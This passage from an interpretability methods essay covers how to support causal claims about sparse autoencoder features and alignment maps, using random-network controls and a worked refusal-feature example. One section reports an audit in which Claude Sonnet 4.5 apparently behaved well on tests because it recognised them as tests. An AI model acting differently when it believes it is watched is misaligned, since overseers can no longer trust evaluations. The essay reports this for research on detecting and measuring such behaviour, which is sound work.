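Two studies from 2026 show problems that splitting doesn't solve. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use SAE features as treatments. For example, they steer a language model along a feature related to civility to produce texts that readers could then rate. Steering also changes correlated features, so a difference in the ratings might come from those. To control for them, Feldman and colleagues compare texts with similar embeddings, after removing the information about the steered feature from the embeddings. Without this step, no steered text would have an unsteered match, because a good embedding also records the steered feature. The correction improved the estimates in their simulations. However, they measure the feature by how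 closely activations align with its decoder direction, so if that direction mixes civility with formality, both will count as the treatment even after the correction.

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, use SAE features as confounders, which are variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. They train the SAE on all the texts and split the sample only to select the features that predict the treatment. In a simulation with newsgroup posts, the true effect was 2 and the only confounder was whether a post was about computers. Ignoring the text gave a bias of 0.153, and matching posts on the selected features reduced it to 0.031. But 35% of the confidence intervals missed the true effect, and results were mixed when a document could have several relevant topics. The method assumes that the features capture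 all the confounding information in the text, which splitting the sample can't guarantee.

### Repeat the whole analysis

Testing on new prompts does not show whether a claim about an SAE feature depends on the dictionary. In the seed comparisons, between a quarter and 70% of features did not reappear, so the researcher should also train SAEs with other seeds, sizes and designs, select features again in each, and repeat the interventions.

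Comparing several runs can show that a broad claim holds when a narrow one doesn't. Suppose a researcher reports that one feature at layer 6 controls whether a verb is singular or plural, but in other runs two or three features control this together. The claim about a single feature then fails, but the claim that layer 6 carries the information may still hold. If it does, the researcher should publish that claim instead.

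Agreement across a few runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If a result appeared in only 55% of runs, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Twenty successes in a row would happen about as often if the result appeared in 86% of runs. The researcher should also decide beforehand what counts as a success, and report the runs that failed.

Repeating an analysis can't reveal an error that every run shares. For example, principal component analysis always returned $A$ and $B$ instead of $U$ and $V$. Repetition also can't show that the network uses the features.

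### Fix the alignment maps beforehand

In alignment search, most of the researcher's freedom is in choosing the map. Choosing the family of maps in advance prevents a researcher from adding layers to the map until the hypothesis fits. The researcher should also decide in advance which of the model's layers to search, how large the subspace will be and how much training to use.

Nobody has found a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, so accuracy at a single level of complexity is hard to interpret. A researcher can give more information by plotting interchange intervention accuracy for a range of maps, such as rotations, general linear maps, and reversible networks with one, two, four and eight layers. The researcher can then make the same plot for a network with random weights and for a rival algorithm.

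The evidence comes from the gaps between the curves. Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer maps scored almost perfectly even on an untrained language model, so their high scores were almost no evidence of what a model had learned. If the correct and rival algorithms have the same curve, the experiment hasn't distinguished them, however high both curves are.

These curves don't rule out parasite features, which can fit even a linear map. A low score for simple maps also can't show whether the algorithm is wrong or the network stores its variables nonlinearly.

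### Run controls that ought to fail

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the salmon result. In neural networks, some false effects are well above chance and survive this correction, so researchers have to compare the effects they find with those in a random network.

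In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, for comparison, on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, based on passages that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

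For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well on random networks as on the trained one. The gap was wider for small models. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell to near chance. The features of random networks therefore probably depend on each word normally having the same vector every time it occurs. A random network still responds consistently to "Tuesday", and a feature that detects "Tuesday" is easy to describe.

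Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, while features in random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers therefore don't claim that SAEs fail to find anything learned in training. But a good description of a feature is poor evidence that it came from training, so a researcher who claims it did should report a measure on which the trained network differs from a random one.

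A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tests four SAE designs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%.

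They then trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma-2-2B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The editing test measured whether swapping feature values could change one of the model's answers without changing a related one, such as changing Paris's country to Japan but not the language spoken there.

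| | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but on these two measures the close matches come from the version whose decoder could move from its starting point. That version isn't very random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that starting point.

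The editing score also overstates how well the fixed versions perform. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the fixed random decoder improved only a third to a half as much as the trained SAE. But both scored 0.70 on another test, which used the single best feature to detect a concept such as a person's profession.

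Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that. A search through tens of thousands of random directions will find some that track a concept, and even some that help to control it. A researcher who reports control through SAE features should therefore run the same search on a random dictionary and report how much better the trained dictionary did.

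*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists less drastic controls, such as re-randomising a single block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. For example, a researcher who claims that layer 8 computes some variable could re-randomise only that layer. If the search finds the variable just as easily, layer 8's training wasn't responsible for it.

The researcher can also test how much a search can extract from the fully trained network, which none of these controls measures. This means giving the same search a nonsense target, such as a coin flip for each prompt or a rule that no sensible algorithm would follow. The supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B failed such a control, because the map could make a missing carry subtract either 3 or 10 from the answer. A random network might not have revealed the problem, since it can't add and so may have no directions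 that reliably change an answer by 10.

### Remove the variable, then change the kind of input

Control shows that changing a variable is enough to change the output. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers often go on to call the variable "the mechanism", which implies that the network cannot produce the behaviour without it. Testing this means removing the variable from an ordinary run and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Removing the carry subspace from Llama barely affected its additions, even though changing the values in that subspace had controlled the answer.

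A removal test can also miss a variable that the model uses. Suppose two pathways each contain enough information to produce the right verb, so the model fails only if the researcher removes both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. Here, the researcher could remove the pathways separately and together, then claim that the model needs at least one of them. The researcher could also remove random directions of similar size, to avoid concluding that the model uses a variable when any similar disturbance would have caused the same damage.

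Both tests should include new kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and steering vectors that become unreliable in unfamiliar settings. A random half of the original sample can't reveal such failures, because it contains the same kinds of prompt as the other half. The best new inputs are those for which rival interpretations predict different results, like the positive restaurant review that separates sentiment from topic.

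### State the claim before testing it

To match a claim to its evidence, Joshi and colleagues propose that the researcher name the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions that count, and the equivalence class of hypotheses that remain consistent with the evidence.

A researcher can classify estimands by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, on which evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a feature is more active when a model refuses a request. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as how the refusal rate changes when someone alters the feature. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the feature had been stronger.

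They apply the ladder to three common methods:

| Method | What researchers want to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts. | The features form a sparse basis that reconstructs the training activations well. |
| Automatic explanations | The feature represents the concept in its description. | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text. |
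| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour. | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts. |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, depending on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

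Counterfactual questions are easier to answer in a neural network than in most sciences, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change to the activation. They are harder when they concern a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, the researcher needs to know which change to the activation corresponds to recognising harm, and what to hold fixed.

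The equivalence class doesn't always have to be small. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single fact requires the individual variables within it. A researcher who wants to make a model more polite therefore doesn't need to determine which directions in a "politeness" subspace are the real variables.

### Is it enough for the variables to be useful?

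Some researchers think a variable only has to serve a purpose, such as prediction or control. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which explains why their team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now judge work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Success on a good proxy task would make the researcher believe the larger goal was closer. A companion post from Google DeepMind adds that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding.

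Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it could tell when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The result was useful even though nobody had a complete account of the model's variables.

Proxy tasks can also expose a bad choice of variables. The DeepMind team expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The team writes that it learned far more from tests like this than from improving reconstruction and sparsity scores.

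Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, which requires ruling out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They regard the SAE classifiers as an example, because the training data hadn't determined which features would generalise. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind post, raises the related worry that the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the goal.

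The Sonnet audit shows why a pragmatist still needs some account of what the variable represents. Subtracting the vector raised the measured rate of misbehavior to 8%. But to conclude that the model would misbehave at about that rate when it doesn't suspect a test, a researcher has to assume that the subtraction removed awareness of testing and little else. A subtraction that also weakened the model's caution could have produced the same increase.

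Requiring identifiable variables is not a complete answer either, because the theorems rest on assumptions that real language models are unlikely to meet. In practice, usefulness and identifiability differ as standards in how they treat untested conditions. Usefulness is a reasonable standard for a tool that will only be used where people can keep checking it. But a tool that has to detect deception in a future model may fail without anyone noticing, so the researcher needs a reason to expect the variable to keep its meaning, as well as good results on today's proxy tasks.

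### "This feature causes refusal"

In a hypothetical case, a researcher notices that an SAE feature is active when a chat model declines harmful requests, and wants to write that the feature causes refusal.

The estimand could be the change in the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when the researcher sets the feature to zero. The permitted interventions would be setting the feature to zero and adding a stated multiple of its decoder direction. Both would be done at one layer, with the other features and the reconstruction error held fixed. Before the tests, the researcher writes down the estimand, the permitted interventions, and the rule for what counts as a refusal.

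The researcher selects and labels the feature using some families of prompts and measures its effects on other families, then repeats this with new seeds, dictionary sizes and SAE designs. The plan should specify whether the unit can be a single feature or a group, even though there is no alignment map here. As controls, the researcher intervenes on other features of similar strength, on the best feature from a random dictionary, and on the feature that best predicts a random split of the prompts. A network with random weights can't refuse requests, so it is useful only for checking the feature's description.

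Each result would permit a different claim:

| What the researcher has shown | What they can write |
|---|---|
| The feature is more active before refusals, on held-out prompts. | "The feature predicts refusal." |
| Adding its direction makes the model refuse more often than the controls do. | "Adding this vector at this layer increases refusals on the tested prompts." |
| Setting it to zero reduces refusals more than the controls do. | "Some refusals on these prompts depend on this feature." |
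| Matched features in new dictionaries have the same effects. | "The effect doesn't depend on one training run." |
| The effects also appear in other languages and in new attempts to trick the model. | "The effect extends to these kinds of prompt." |

Even if every test succeeded, the feature might represent recognition of harm rather than refusal. The two usually occur together, so both interpretations would remain in the equivalence class. To separate them, the researcher could look at harmless requests that the model refuses for some other reason, and at harmful ones that it recognises as harmful but answers anyway. Until then, the strongest claim the researcher could defend would be: "In this model, setting this feature to zero at this layer makes refusals of harmful requests less common, across the prompt types and dictionaries we tested. We have not established whether the feature represents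 refusal itself or the recognition of harm."
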